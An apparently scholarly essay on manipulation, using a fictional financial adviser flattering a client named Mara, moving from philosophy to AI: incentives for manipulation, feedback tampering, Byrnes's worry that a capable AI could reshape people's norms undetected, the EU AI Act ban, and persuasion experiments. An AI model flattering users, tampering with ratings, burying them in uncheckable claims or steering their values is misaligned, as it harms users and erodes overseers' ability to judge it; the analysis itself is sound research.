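Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, argues that philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend and too little on what they fail to do. He thinks manipulators don't care whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the person they are influencing. A method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what she has reason to do because she recognises those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, as a formal argument can, by helping someone see why something matters.

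Klenk's main test is whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had not revealed reasons. Mara's adviser would probably have complimented her anyway, as long as it helped him sell the fund. He would then be manipulating her even if he believed the compliment, thought it relevant and told her about his commission. The compliment is therefore easier to classify on this account than on the others.

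But it also covers much more. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because she has found that they care about it. He counts this as manipulation, as Gorin does in similar cases. By the same reasoning, an adviser who showed Mara a complete and accurate table of fees would be manipulating her if he would have used flattery instead had it worked better. A more conscientious adviser could show her the same table without manipulating her, and Mara couldn't tell which kind of adviser she had by checking the numbers.

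Klenk limits how much care the account requires. Someone who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine doesn't have to care about every reader's goals, as long as they care that the poster helps readers see their reasons. The account also allows for unintentional manipulation, since people can sulk or use charm to get their way without noticing it.

The verdicts below assume that the adviser wants only his commission and would use whatever worked. His evidence is complete. He believes that Mara thinks for herself, but he doesn't believe that this has anything to do with the fund. He makes the remark about credit to win her trust.

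| Account | Evidence | Lie | Compliment | Remark about credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No, she reasons from a false premise | No, unless appealing to an unconscious motive is enough | No |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Yes | Yes, because he thinks it is irrelevant | Only if he wants more trust than he thinks he deserves |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if her trust in him counts as a weakness | Yes, if she couldn't easily notice what it appeals to | Only if she couldn't easily notice its effect on her trust |
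| Pressure | No | No | Only if refusing would hurt her self-image | Only if it makes refusing costly |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, and that influences can only resemble the clearest examples more or less closely. The features he lists include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, and unwanted effects on the target. The compliment has several of these to some degree. But Cohen also counts much ordinary tact as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. On his view, knowing that the compliment was manipulative would do little to help us judge whether the adviser should have given it.

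Barnhill argues that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation is less important than identifying the feature that makes people suspicious and asking whether it is a problem. In Mara's case, the main suspicious feature is that the compliment affects her choice without telling her anything useful about the fund. A critic can object to that without settling whether the adviser was sincere or whether Mara knew her own motives.

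### Damaging a person's ability to tell their own story

The compliment leaves Mara's confidence in her own judgement intact, and probably increases it. Gaslighting, by contrast, is a sustained attempt to make someone doubt her own memories, perceptions and judgement, often until she no longer feels able to disagree. In narrative gaslighting, the influencer does this while the target is trying to tell the story of her own past.

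He can attack her memory by insisting that an event never happened. He can accept her memories but deny that she understands how the events fit together or why they mattered. Or he can dispute the words she uses for the events, by telling her that what happened wasn't harassment or that she doesn't know what harassment means. Usually he combines these methods over a long period.

The sociologist Paige Sweet interviewed a woman, Susan, who had called the police after her boyfriend assaulted her. While Susan was telling an officer what had happened, her boyfriend interrupted. In a tone of false concern, he said she knew he hadn't done it and asked whether she was blanking out. His interruption undermined her account of the assault and her perceived ability to give one, and made the police less likely to believe her.

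People who remember an event differently aren't gaslighting each other just because they disagree. The adviser who suggests that Mara sold her shares through good judgement isn't gaslighting her either, since he leaves her free to compare his interpretation with her own. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, her memory of needing a deposit for a flat limited how far he could change her beliefs. If he first convinced her that she had imagined needing the deposit, that limit would disappear and he could persuade her of much more. Gaslighting therefore does more damage than a single false belief, because it weakens her ability to reject other false beliefs.

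If this continues long enough, a person may come to rely on someone else's story. Wieland's *The Abnegated Self* describes people who can give reasons for what they do and a narrative about their lives, but both belong to someone else. This can result from oppression, from domination by one person, or from willing devotion to a leader or an idea. In a simple version, a woman wants whatever her husband wants, and accepts a reason as her own only if it is his.

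Wieland lists four features of a strong self. It fits the person's reasons and desires, it continues over time, the person endorses it on reflection, and other people recognise it. A borrowed self can appear to have all four. If Mara adopted her adviser's account of her, she could tell a coherent story, approve of it and have friends who recognised her in it. An observer who checked only whether her story was consistent would find nothing wrong.

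Wieland argues that the missing element is the source, since a strong self must develop from the person's own point of view. This is hard to apply because everyone gets some beliefs about themselves from parents, friends and teachers. Wieland allows for this by treating selfhood as a matter of degree and requiring that people adopt such beliefs autonomously. But asking whether Mara adopted a belief autonomously is much the same as asking whether someone manipulated her into it.

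Wieland also warns against trying to help such people by guessing what they would have wanted if nobody had dominated them. If a woman asks for a medical procedure because her husband wants her to have it, nobody knows what she would otherwise have chosen, and a guess would impose yet another person's wishes on her. Wieland concludes that others should respect her request and treat her as someone with a strong self, partly because people develop a strong self by being treated as if they had one, but admits that this is unsatisfying. An influencer who wants to free Mara from a false story about herself may likewise just be replacing it with his own story about her.

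### Therapy, teaching and encouragement

Therapists and teachers often try to change how people see themselves. Suppose a man says he has left five jobs because his managers were fools, and his therapist suggests that he leaves whenever he expects someone to criticise him. If he accepts this, his self-narrative changes, and his next decision about a job may change too. An account of manipulation should distinguish the therapist's suggestion from what Mara's adviser does.

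If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, the therapist can defend herself by saying that she and her client are reasoning together. That defence suits a discussion of his jobs, but it suits treatments that change feelings or habits directly less well. The Encyclopedia points out that graphic warnings about smoking and moral appeals to imagine being in another person's place also work partly through feelings, yet don't seem manipulative. Counting all emotional appeals as rational would clear these of manipulation, but it would also clear some guilt trips.

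Noggle judges whether therapy is manipulative by the direction in which it moves the patient. On his account, a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match what the patient already thinks he has reason to do is counselling him, not manipulating him. This is convincing when the patient chose the goal himself, such as getting over a fear of flying. It is less convincing when the therapist is changing the patient's beliefs about who he is and what he should want, because those beliefs can't also be the standard for judging the change. The only standard left is the therapist's view of what is ideal for the patient, and by that standard a therapist who sincerely traced every problem to childhood could never manipulate a patient by telling him so.

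Another excuse for the therapist's influence is that the client knows the therapist wants to change how he thinks, and has agreed to it. This distinguishes therapy from secret influence, but his general consent doesn't show that he understands how a particular remark affects him. He may accept the account of his five jobs mainly because he wants the therapist's approval, and be no more aware of this than Mara is of her wish for recognition.

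Whether teachers manipulate through pressure is a harder question. A student may work harder because she doesn't want to disappoint a teacher she admires, much as the patient took the drug to please his doctor. If all such pressure were manipulation, many good teachers would be manipulators. Rudinow counts pressure as manipulation only when it is aimed at a weakness. That would excuse most of these teachers, but not one who deliberately used a student's fear of rejection.

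Klenk's account gives therapists a better defence. A therapist who chooses an interpretation because it could help her client see his reasons will want him to compare it with what he remembers, and will drop it if it doesn't fit. The adviser isn't interested in whether Mara's independence matters to the fund. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children, who can't yet follow many reasons, and thinks this becomes harder to justify as they grow up.

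Therapists who care but are mistaken still pose a difficulty. Klenk also requires the chosen method to actually reveal reasons, and his formal definition counts failing either condition as manipulation. Read literally, this definition makes a conscientious therapist a manipulator whenever her interpretation misleads her client. His description of manipulation as a lack of care suggests that she is not one, which is more plausible. She has made a mistake, and whether she is negligent should depend on how she responds to signs that she is wrong.

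Influence can be manipulative even when it benefits the person. The Encyclopedia gives the examples of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more choices in life, and a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. The friend's action may be justified overall, but an honest way of helping her still seems preferable. According to Renzo, this is because the friend treats the woman's success as his own end and doesn't leave her free to decide whether to pursue it.

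Gorin defends a stronger view about a severely depressed patient. Her doctor uses a framing effect to help her make a decision that agrees with her considered judgement but that depression has made difficult. Gorin calls this manipulation but sees nothing wrong with it, because the patient isn't responding to reasons well enough and the doctor is guiding her towards something she has good reason to do from her own point of view. A therapist couldn't use this defence for a new self-narrative that the client had never endorsed. Mara's adviser couldn't use it either, since she can consider evidence about the fund.

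Encouragement raises a further problem because it can become true by being believed. Suppose a student has finished about half of her essays, and her teacher tells her that she is someone who finishes what she starts. If she believes him and finishes the next three, the description becomes more accurate. Noggle's test depends on whether the teacher thought this belief was ideal for her, and he may not have asked whether it was true yet. He could avoid the problem by pointing out that she finished every essay she had planned in advance. That is also encouraging, but she can check it, and it shows her what to do next time.

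The friend who talks a man out of a quarrel by reminding him that he has never held grudges is in a similar position. If he never has, the man may recognise a value he forgot in his anger and be glad of the reminder. But his record isn't evidence of whether the other person has treated him badly this time. A friend who cared about his reasons would be willing to discuss that too, even if the quarrel then went ahead.

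## Defining manipulation for AI systems and in law

Philosophers can leave hard cases open, but developers who want to prevent manipulation need a test they can apply to an AI system, and courts need elements that lawyers can prove. Many philosophical accounts of manipulation depend on what the influencer believes, intends or cares about. Mara could at least ask her adviser whether he thought her independence had anything to do with the fund, but if she asked an AI adviser, nobody would know whether to trust the answer.

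### Four elements and how to measure them

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break manipulation down into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They focus mainly on systems that manipulate people without any designer meaning them to. They review ways of measuring each element but don't combine the four into a single definition.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how a system's decisions affect its surroundings and how those surroundings affect its reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through some variable, the system has an incentive to control that variable. For example, a recommender that is rewarded over many sessions can get more reward by changing a user now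 in ways that make later rewards easier to get.

Suppose a developer trains an AI adviser to complete sales. In a diagram of its conversations with Mara, one path runs from the adviser's message through her opinion of the fund to the sale, and another runs through her opinion of herself. The adviser has an incentive to influence both opinions, so the diagram doesn't distinguish showing her a table of fees from complimenting her. Someone has to decide that the second path is off limits. The developer could then train the adviser as if its messages didn't affect Mara's opinion of herself, so that it would gain nothing in training from flattering her.

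An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove that manipulation happens, because a system may never learn to exploit it. Manipulation can also happen without an incentive. For example, a language model that learned flattery from human writing might flatter people without being rewarded for it. The diagram is hard to draw too, because it needs separate places for what a person believes and what she wants, and a compliment can affect both.

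Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent only if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They describe Ashton's definition, based on criminal law, in which a system intends a result if it has alternatives to its action, can observe the result, foresees that the action will cause it, and benefits from it. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an action if it has alternatives and expects none of them to be better. Applying either definition requires knowing what the system expects and values, which is hard to determine from a language model's internals.

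Researchers could instead test whether a system changes its behaviour when the effects of its actions change. They might replace Mara with simulated clients who dislike compliments and see whether the adviser finds another way to sell. If it did, that would suggest it was pursuing sales, but not that it represented Mara's wish for recognition. It may only have learned which sentences lead to sales. A good teacher also changes her explanations until a pupil understands, so evidence of planning doesn't distinguish manipulation from teaching.

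Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether they noticed the influence, but people may be wrong, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Researchers could also measure how well people understand the system. Carroll and colleagues point out that users may not know how it makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or even that it is there, and that it is unclear which kind of ignorance should count. Mara's ignorance is different, because she could know all of this about the adviser and still not notice what its compliment appeals to in her.

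An action harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it, so judging harm requires a comparison. Comparing a person with how she was before the conversation doesn't work well, since people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers instead estimate how people would have changed without the system. But a person might have become more politically extreme without it, and "without a recommender" could mean random posts, the newest posts or a competitor's choices. Others leave designers to decide which parts of a person a system should have no incentive to change.

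A stricter approach counts all intentional influence as manipulation, even if it does no harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a system that chooses maths exercises to help students learn. They see some promise in asking people how they want a system to influence them and, afterwards, whether they approve of the change. This would rely less on the designers' values, but a company may not want to follow the answers.

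A rule against false statements would be easier to enforce, but it would miss manipulation that uses true ones. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real plane crashes. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) gives a mathematical example. A cautious player chooses left or right, and then a second player decides what they both get. Going left earns the first player 0 or 2, and going right earns her 1 or 3. She goes right because that guarantees her at least 1, and the second player's best choice then gives her 3.

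Now suppose the second player truthfully promises to give her 2 if she goes left. Left becomes the safer choice, so she takes it and gets 2 instead of 3, while the second player gets 3 instead of 2. True information can therefore make a person worse off. The first player could have avoided the loss by working out what the second player wanted, but in this model she considers only the worst that could happen. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that in longer games with two options at every turn and n decisions for each player, at most n such promises are needed to bring about any outcome that truthful promises make possible.

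### A definition that does not require intent

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoid the problem of intent by leaving it out. They call a language system's communication manipulative if a person registers something from the system and responds in a way that benefits it, for at least one of these reasons:

- the communication bypassed her rational deliberation;
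- she adopted a faulty mental state;
- she was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on her if she didn't do what it said.

They measure benefit by the system's objective, such as a higher reward. This separates systematic manipulation from mistakes, since a false statement that gains the system nothing is only an error. An AI adviser that earns rewards for sales benefits when Mara buys. If its rewards came from her ratings, it could benefit just by pleasing her. Kenton and colleagues worry that a system could manipulate people into rating it more highly, which they call feedback tampering. They suggest having someone other than the user judge the conversation. That person would not have enjoyed the compliment and might mark it down.

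However, Carroll and colleagues object that the objective alone isn't enough to show a benefit, because a system can learn to manipulate from its training data. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, flattery learned this way might count as a harmless mistake even if Mara bought the fund because of it.

Kenton and colleagues list charming someone with compliments as their first example of behaviour that might be manipulative. Deciding whether Mara's compliment meets their definition still requires judging whether it bypassed her deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state or put her under pressure. The definition is easier to satisfy because any one of these is enough, but it doesn't settle the disputes about any of them.

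Kenton and colleagues' definition is also very broad. They admit that it may cover frightening pictures of the effects of smoking, moving stories, and jokes that briefly mislead people. They accept this because they would rather know about all such behaviour and then decide which of it to prevent. That is reasonable for a developer looking for problems before releasing a system, but the definition is too broad for a legal ban, which would cover most novels.

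### A definition for self-narrative cases

Neither of these approaches deals specifically with motives that people leave out of their self-narratives. The definition below is a construction for cases like Mara's and doesn't come from the literature. An influencer manipulates a target through her self-narrative if:

1. the influencer selects a message for its effect on her choice through some motive;
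2. she would disown that motive as a reason for the choice;
3. the effect would disappear if she knew why the influencer had selected the message.

The effect is the difference that the appeal makes to her choice:

effect = P(she buys | facts and appeal) − P(she buys | facts alone)

Suppose that 40 of every 100 clients like Mara buy the fund after seeing the facts, and 60 buy if the adviser adds the compliment. If they also knew that he chose the compliment to appeal to their wish for recognition, only 40 would buy. The compliment then raises the share who buy by 20 percentage points, and knowing its purpose removes the whole increase. If Mara would deny that recognition had anything to do with her choice, the adviser has manipulated her.

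The table of fees doesn't meet the definition because it appeals to her wish for good returns, which she would happily admit. The lie about the fund's losing years appeals to the same wish, so it doesn't meet the definition either. A separate rule against deception covers lies. The adviser openly names one motive by remarking that she seems to want credit for spotting the fund, but the remark could still be manipulation if the adviser chose it to appeal to another motive she would also deny, such as a wish to be understood.

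A therapist who tells a man that he leaves jobs whenever he expects criticism isn't normally manipulating him either. Her suggestion is supposed to work by making him aware of his motive, so it should still work if he knows why she made it.

The definition wrongly includes some ordinary kindness. For example, a client might ask a therapist to help him stop drinking, while insisting that he doesn't care what anyone thinks of him. The therapist has noticed that he attends more regularly when someone expects him, so she tells him, truthfully, that she looks forward to hearing about his week. He would deny that this affected him, and if he knew why she had said it, he would feel handled and the remark would stop working. Her remark meets all three conditions, although most people would call it tactful encouragement.

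The definition also wrongly excludes influence that people can see through but can't resist. Suppose that whenever Mara thinks about selling a fund that is losing money, an AI adviser tells her that most people lose their nerve at this point. She works out what it is doing and resents it, but she can't bear to seem timid, so she keeps the fund. Because the remark still works after she understands it, it isn't manipulation under the definition. Yet the adviser is exploiting a fear that she doesn't want to act on.

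An exception for goals that a person has chosen would exclude the therapist, and dropping the third condition for people who can't resist would include the AI adviser. But somebody would then have to decide which goals were really the client's own and whether Mara was unable to resist or had just changed her mind, and a precise definition should make such judgements unnecessary.

The conditions are also hard to test. An AI adviser may have no representation of Mara's motives. "Selects" can then only mean that the adviser would have said something else if the compliment had not appealed to that motive. Testing the third condition would mean comparing people who knew why the adviser had chosen the message with people who didn't. If those who knew bought less, they might just have stopped trusting the adviser, as Barron and Fries's investors seem to have doubted true messages after learning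 about advisers' incentives.

### Whether there is anything to define

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that any definition of manipulation could constrain a very capable AI. He studies how to make a future AI safe if its motives work somewhat like a person's. He imagines giving it both a wish for people to feel good and something like pride in respecting their preferences and norms. He fears that the first motive would win, because the AI could gradually change people's norms until they approved of whatever it wanted. A definition of manipulation that the AI could neither misread nor exploit might prevent this.

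Byrnes's argument starts from the fact that people don't fully know what they want from the long-term future, and that what they come to want depends partly on whom they talk to. Developers often say that AI should help people get what they want. An AI built to do this could satisfy someone by changing their goals. To rule this out, its developers would have to distinguish good ways of changing a person's goals, which people call counsel, from bad ones, which they call manipulation.

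People make this distinction intuitively, but Byrnes thinks they rely on a false idea of free will to do so. They experience their wants as starting with themselves, with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and that person presses it, we trace the act to Bob's will instead of theirs, so we say that Bob manipulated them. But both Bob's wants and the other person's have earlier causes, such as the hormone an empty stomach releases, which makes someone hungry. Byrnes adds that people also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

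The better a system can predict someone, the less it can rely on this intuitive idea. A human adviser with only a vague idea of how Mara will react can present the facts and leave the rest to her. An AI that could predict her reaction to every possible sentence would know in advance what she would decide after hearing each one, even if it only told her the fees. Byrnes compares this to writing software, where a programmer can ignore the effects of the code but can't meaningfully let the program decide for itself.

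Byrnes considers the hopeful possibility that a false idea might do no harm. Someone to whom the moon seems to follow people as they walk at night can still work at NASA, but they would plan a flight to the moon using physics and ignore that impression. Byrnes expects a capable AI to plan in the same way, using accurate models of people that don't include the idea of manipulation. It could sincerely want not to manipulate anyone and still steer people wherever it liked, while thinking of this as helpful advice. He notes that people who are good at influencing others already tend to describe what they do in flattering terms.

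### The alternatives Byrnes rejects

One alternative is to compare what a person wants after talking to an AI with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed penalising any difference as a stopgap, because he didn't know how to separate good changes from bad ones. He conceded that this would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objects that plain facts can also change what a person wants.

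Another is to compare her with an idealised version of herself who has unlimited time to think in good conditions. An AI would be manipulating her if it pushed her away from the conclusions that version would reach, and counselling her if it pushed her towards them. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but it isn't clear that such reflection would have a definite result, or one we would like, since someone who thought for ever might go mad. He also has no idea how to train an AI to care about something so abstract.

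The alternative that fits people's intuitions best is an AI that gives relevant information and is indifferent to what anyone ends up wanting. Byrnes rejects this alternative because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them. To do this well, an AI has to care whether people understand, notice where they are confused, and look for better ways to explain. Doing so steers their beliefs, which also affects what they want.

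Finally, developers could limit an AI's overall impact, on the grounds that changing someone's goals has unusually large consequences. But good advice can have equally large ones. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking may change the patient's life more than a salesman who flatters him into buying a watch.

An AI could also learn from people's own judgements which conversations are good and which are bad, without a definition of manipulation. Byrnes takes this idea seriously, but an AI that can gradually change people's judgement can change the standard it is supposed to meet.

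### Replies to Byrnes

Harms replied that his proposal was meant to protect only what people ultimately value, not their plans for getting it. Under it, an AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell him harrowing stories about pigs that changed how much he cared about them. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but said he still didn't know how to build this distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

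Harms's distinction wouldn't protect Mara. The compliment changes which purchase seems to fit her values, but it needn't change how much she values recognition, good returns or independence. By this test, it looks more like telling her that a shop is closed.

Other commenters on the post question how much depends on free will. One describes deception without mentioning free will. In this description, a system communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give someone incorrect beliefs, and she then acts in a way that serves the system's preferences instead of her own. This works well for lies, but it may not cover Mara's case because it requires false beliefs, and she may be as independent-minded as the adviser tells her she is.

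Another commenter agrees that there is no sharp line, but thinks people can draw one well enough for themselves. A user could tell an AI to avoid anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. A critic answers that the AI might find methods that would have horrified the user beforehand but wouldn't seem manipulative at the time. The AI might also steer the user away from asking the question that would reveal the problem.

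Another proposal uses the concept of legitimacy instead of manipulation. People trust some ways their opinions might change, such as learning more, but not others, such as getting drunk. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect to want more after trying it. An AI could learn which changes a person now regards as legitimate, and respect that. The commenter who proposed this admits that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and probably as complicated as human values.

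One commenter also describes, with low confidence, an idea from the research group ARC. An AI would take an action only if the person's possible future selves approved of it overall, including those who would exist if it had acted differently. Suppose an advert could persuade anyone to want a world full of paperclips. Most of the person's future selves would never have seen the advert, and an honest AI could tell them what would happen if they saw it. They would hate that outcome, so the AI wouldn't show the advert. In Mara's case, versions of her who had never heard the compliment would help judge it. This avoids letting manipulated people approve their own manipulation, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give each version.

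The most useful suggestion for ordinary advisers is that an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence without aiming for any particular conclusion. This answers part of Byrnes's objection to indifference, because such a system would still work hard to explain things. A developer could reward an AI adviser when clients correctly answer questions about the fund rather than when they buy it. The adviser would still have to choose which facts to explain, but it would have much less reason to flatter clients.

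Byrnes makes a good case that the everyday idea of manipulation would be a weak safeguard against an AI that had its own plans for the future and could predict people almost perfectly. He doesn't show that the idea is useless for weaker systems. Being able to predict someone's choice also doesn't make all ways of influencing it equivalent. A doctor may be sure that a patient will refuse a drug after seeing the trial results, but the patient still refuses because of the results. Byrnes himself allows that a muddled everyday concept can have a precise counterpart that captures much of what people mean by it.

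### The ban in the EU AI Act

Legislators have to regulate manipulation without a perfect definition of it. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

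The ban is still in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, but *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that the amendment rolled back nothing that already applied and added two banned practices to the existing eight. The new bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover apps that create fake nude images and systems that produce child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

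The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out what the Commission's guidelines require for a breach of Article 5(1)(a):

- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have;
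- this causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to;
- there is a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques, but the guidelines describe them as exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can apply when nobody at the company meant to manipulate anyone. It doesn't apply if the effect was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so it could apply to the AI adviser that plays on Mara's fear of seeming timid.

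The definitions differ in which of Carroll and colleagues' four elements they require:

| Element | Kenton and colleagues | The constructed definition | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, the system must benefit | No | No |
| Intent | No | Yes, the influencer must select the message for its effect | No, the effect can be enough |
| Covertness | No | Yes, knowledge must remove the effect | Not always |
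| Harm | No | No | Yes, and it must be significant |

The requirement of significant harm lets the EU use a broad idea of manipulation without banning films and most advertising. But it also makes the ban unlikely to cover much of the influence people worry about. Under the guidelines, emotional appeals fall outside the ban if the system is transparent and gives accurate information, so the ban's scope may depend heavily on what counts as transparent.

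### Whether flattering Mara would be illegal

The ban covers AI systems, so a human adviser who complimented Mara without using one could not break it. If an AI adviser in the EU gave her the same compliment, a lawyer would have to show that it had used a manipulative technique. The compliment isn't subliminal in the ordinary sense, because she hears all of it. The guidelines give examples of subliminal techniques such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) favoured a broader meaning that would include any influence whose workings a person probably doesn't notice. That could cover the compliment and a lot of ordinary salesmanship.

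A wish for recognition might count as a psychological vulnerability, especially if the adviser had inferred it from a year of private conversations. A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) on exploiting vulnerable people wouldn't help Mara, because it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Franklin and colleagues quote a draft from June 2023 that also mentioned "known or predicted personality traits", which would have come closer to her case.

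The lawyer would then have to show that the compliment impaired Mara's ability to make an informed decision. Franklin and colleagues propose that an informed decision requires accurate information, comprehension, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the test circular, since a court would need to know whether the adviser had manipulated Mara before deciding whether it had impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The requirement that she understand the AI's influence is more useful, because she could know everything about the fund and still not understand why the compliment appealed to her.

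Proving that Mara would otherwise have refused is difficult even with good data. In the earlier example, the compliment raised the number of buyers from 40 to 60 in every 100 clients. If the compliment put nobody off, 20 of those 60 buyers would not have bought without it. The chance that it made the difference for any one buyer, including Mara, would then be only one in three. An experiment could clearly show that the compliment changed the group's behaviour without showing which clients it had influenced.

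The law may not require proof about one particular person. The ban also covers groups, and the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban follows a similar idea in EU consumer law, where a practice only has to be likely to influence the average consumer. But if an AI writes a different message for each person, it isn't clear which average consumer a court should imagine. A compliment that would make most people laugh might work on Mara because it fits what she told the adviser.

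The outcome would probably depend on how much harm she suffered. Paying slightly higher fees on a reasonable fund is unlikely to count as significant harm, but losing most of her savings in an unsuitable one could. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The harm to each person must still be significant, so a company that used flattery to cost a million people ten euros each might not break this ban.

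It would be even harder to prosecute a change to Mara's self-narrative that did no immediate damage. Franklin and colleagues warned that a ban focused on behaviour might miss systems that change people's preferences now and their behaviour much later. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by including subliminal techniques that affect how people form opinions and values. A lawyer would still have to connect the adviser's compliments to a significant harm, perhaps years afterwards.

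A single compliment to Mara about thinking for herself would therefore probably be legal under Article 5. The case for a violation would be stronger if an AI adviser learned from private conversations how much she feared seeming timid, repeatedly used that fear to keep her in a bad investment, and cost her a large part of her savings. Even for the single compliment, the company might face a claim under consumer law, which doesn't require proof that the compliment changed what she did, or under data protection law, which requires companies to use personal information fairly.

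## What AI persuaders do now and what more capable ones could add

Whether the law should do more about AI advisers depends partly on how well they persuade. In recent experiments, AI systems changed people's opinions and donations more than skilled humans did. The AI systems seem to have done this mainly by giving people a lot of information. There is much less evidence that they exploit people's self-narratives, or that effects this large occur in everyday life.

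### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

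| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours of paid time researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Yet no debater in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

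The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. AI still led them by 4.1 points.

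The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to roughly the coached debaters' reply length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it did about as well as the debaters, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

This restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower than people who talked to the unrestricted one. They also rated how well it understood them about 7 points lower.

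These results, and one about the human persuaders, count against the idea that AI currently persuades people by exploiting their self-narratives. For 71 per cent of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

The researchers told the AI systems to persuade with information, so the experiments don't show what the same systems could do with an account of someone's life. The restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims at the same time. Its effect is therefore strong evidence that the amount of material matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims matters more than speed or length.

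Persuasion with facts isn't necessarily rational persuasion either. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to inspect any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up. An AI adviser might therefore bypass Mara's judgement without flattering her, by giving her more figures than she could check.

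### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to donate money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

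The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. Participants also rated their partner on seven possible methods of persuasion, including identity labelling (describing someone as a certain kind of person). They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven, with the largest differences in helping people plan what to do and in building their commitment. These ratings might mean that the AI appealed to participants' self-image, but people who had just given money may have rated everything about the conversation more highly.

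The sums were also small. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) points out that donating a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary charitable giving. Mara could be generous with a bonus she had just received and still be careful with her savings.

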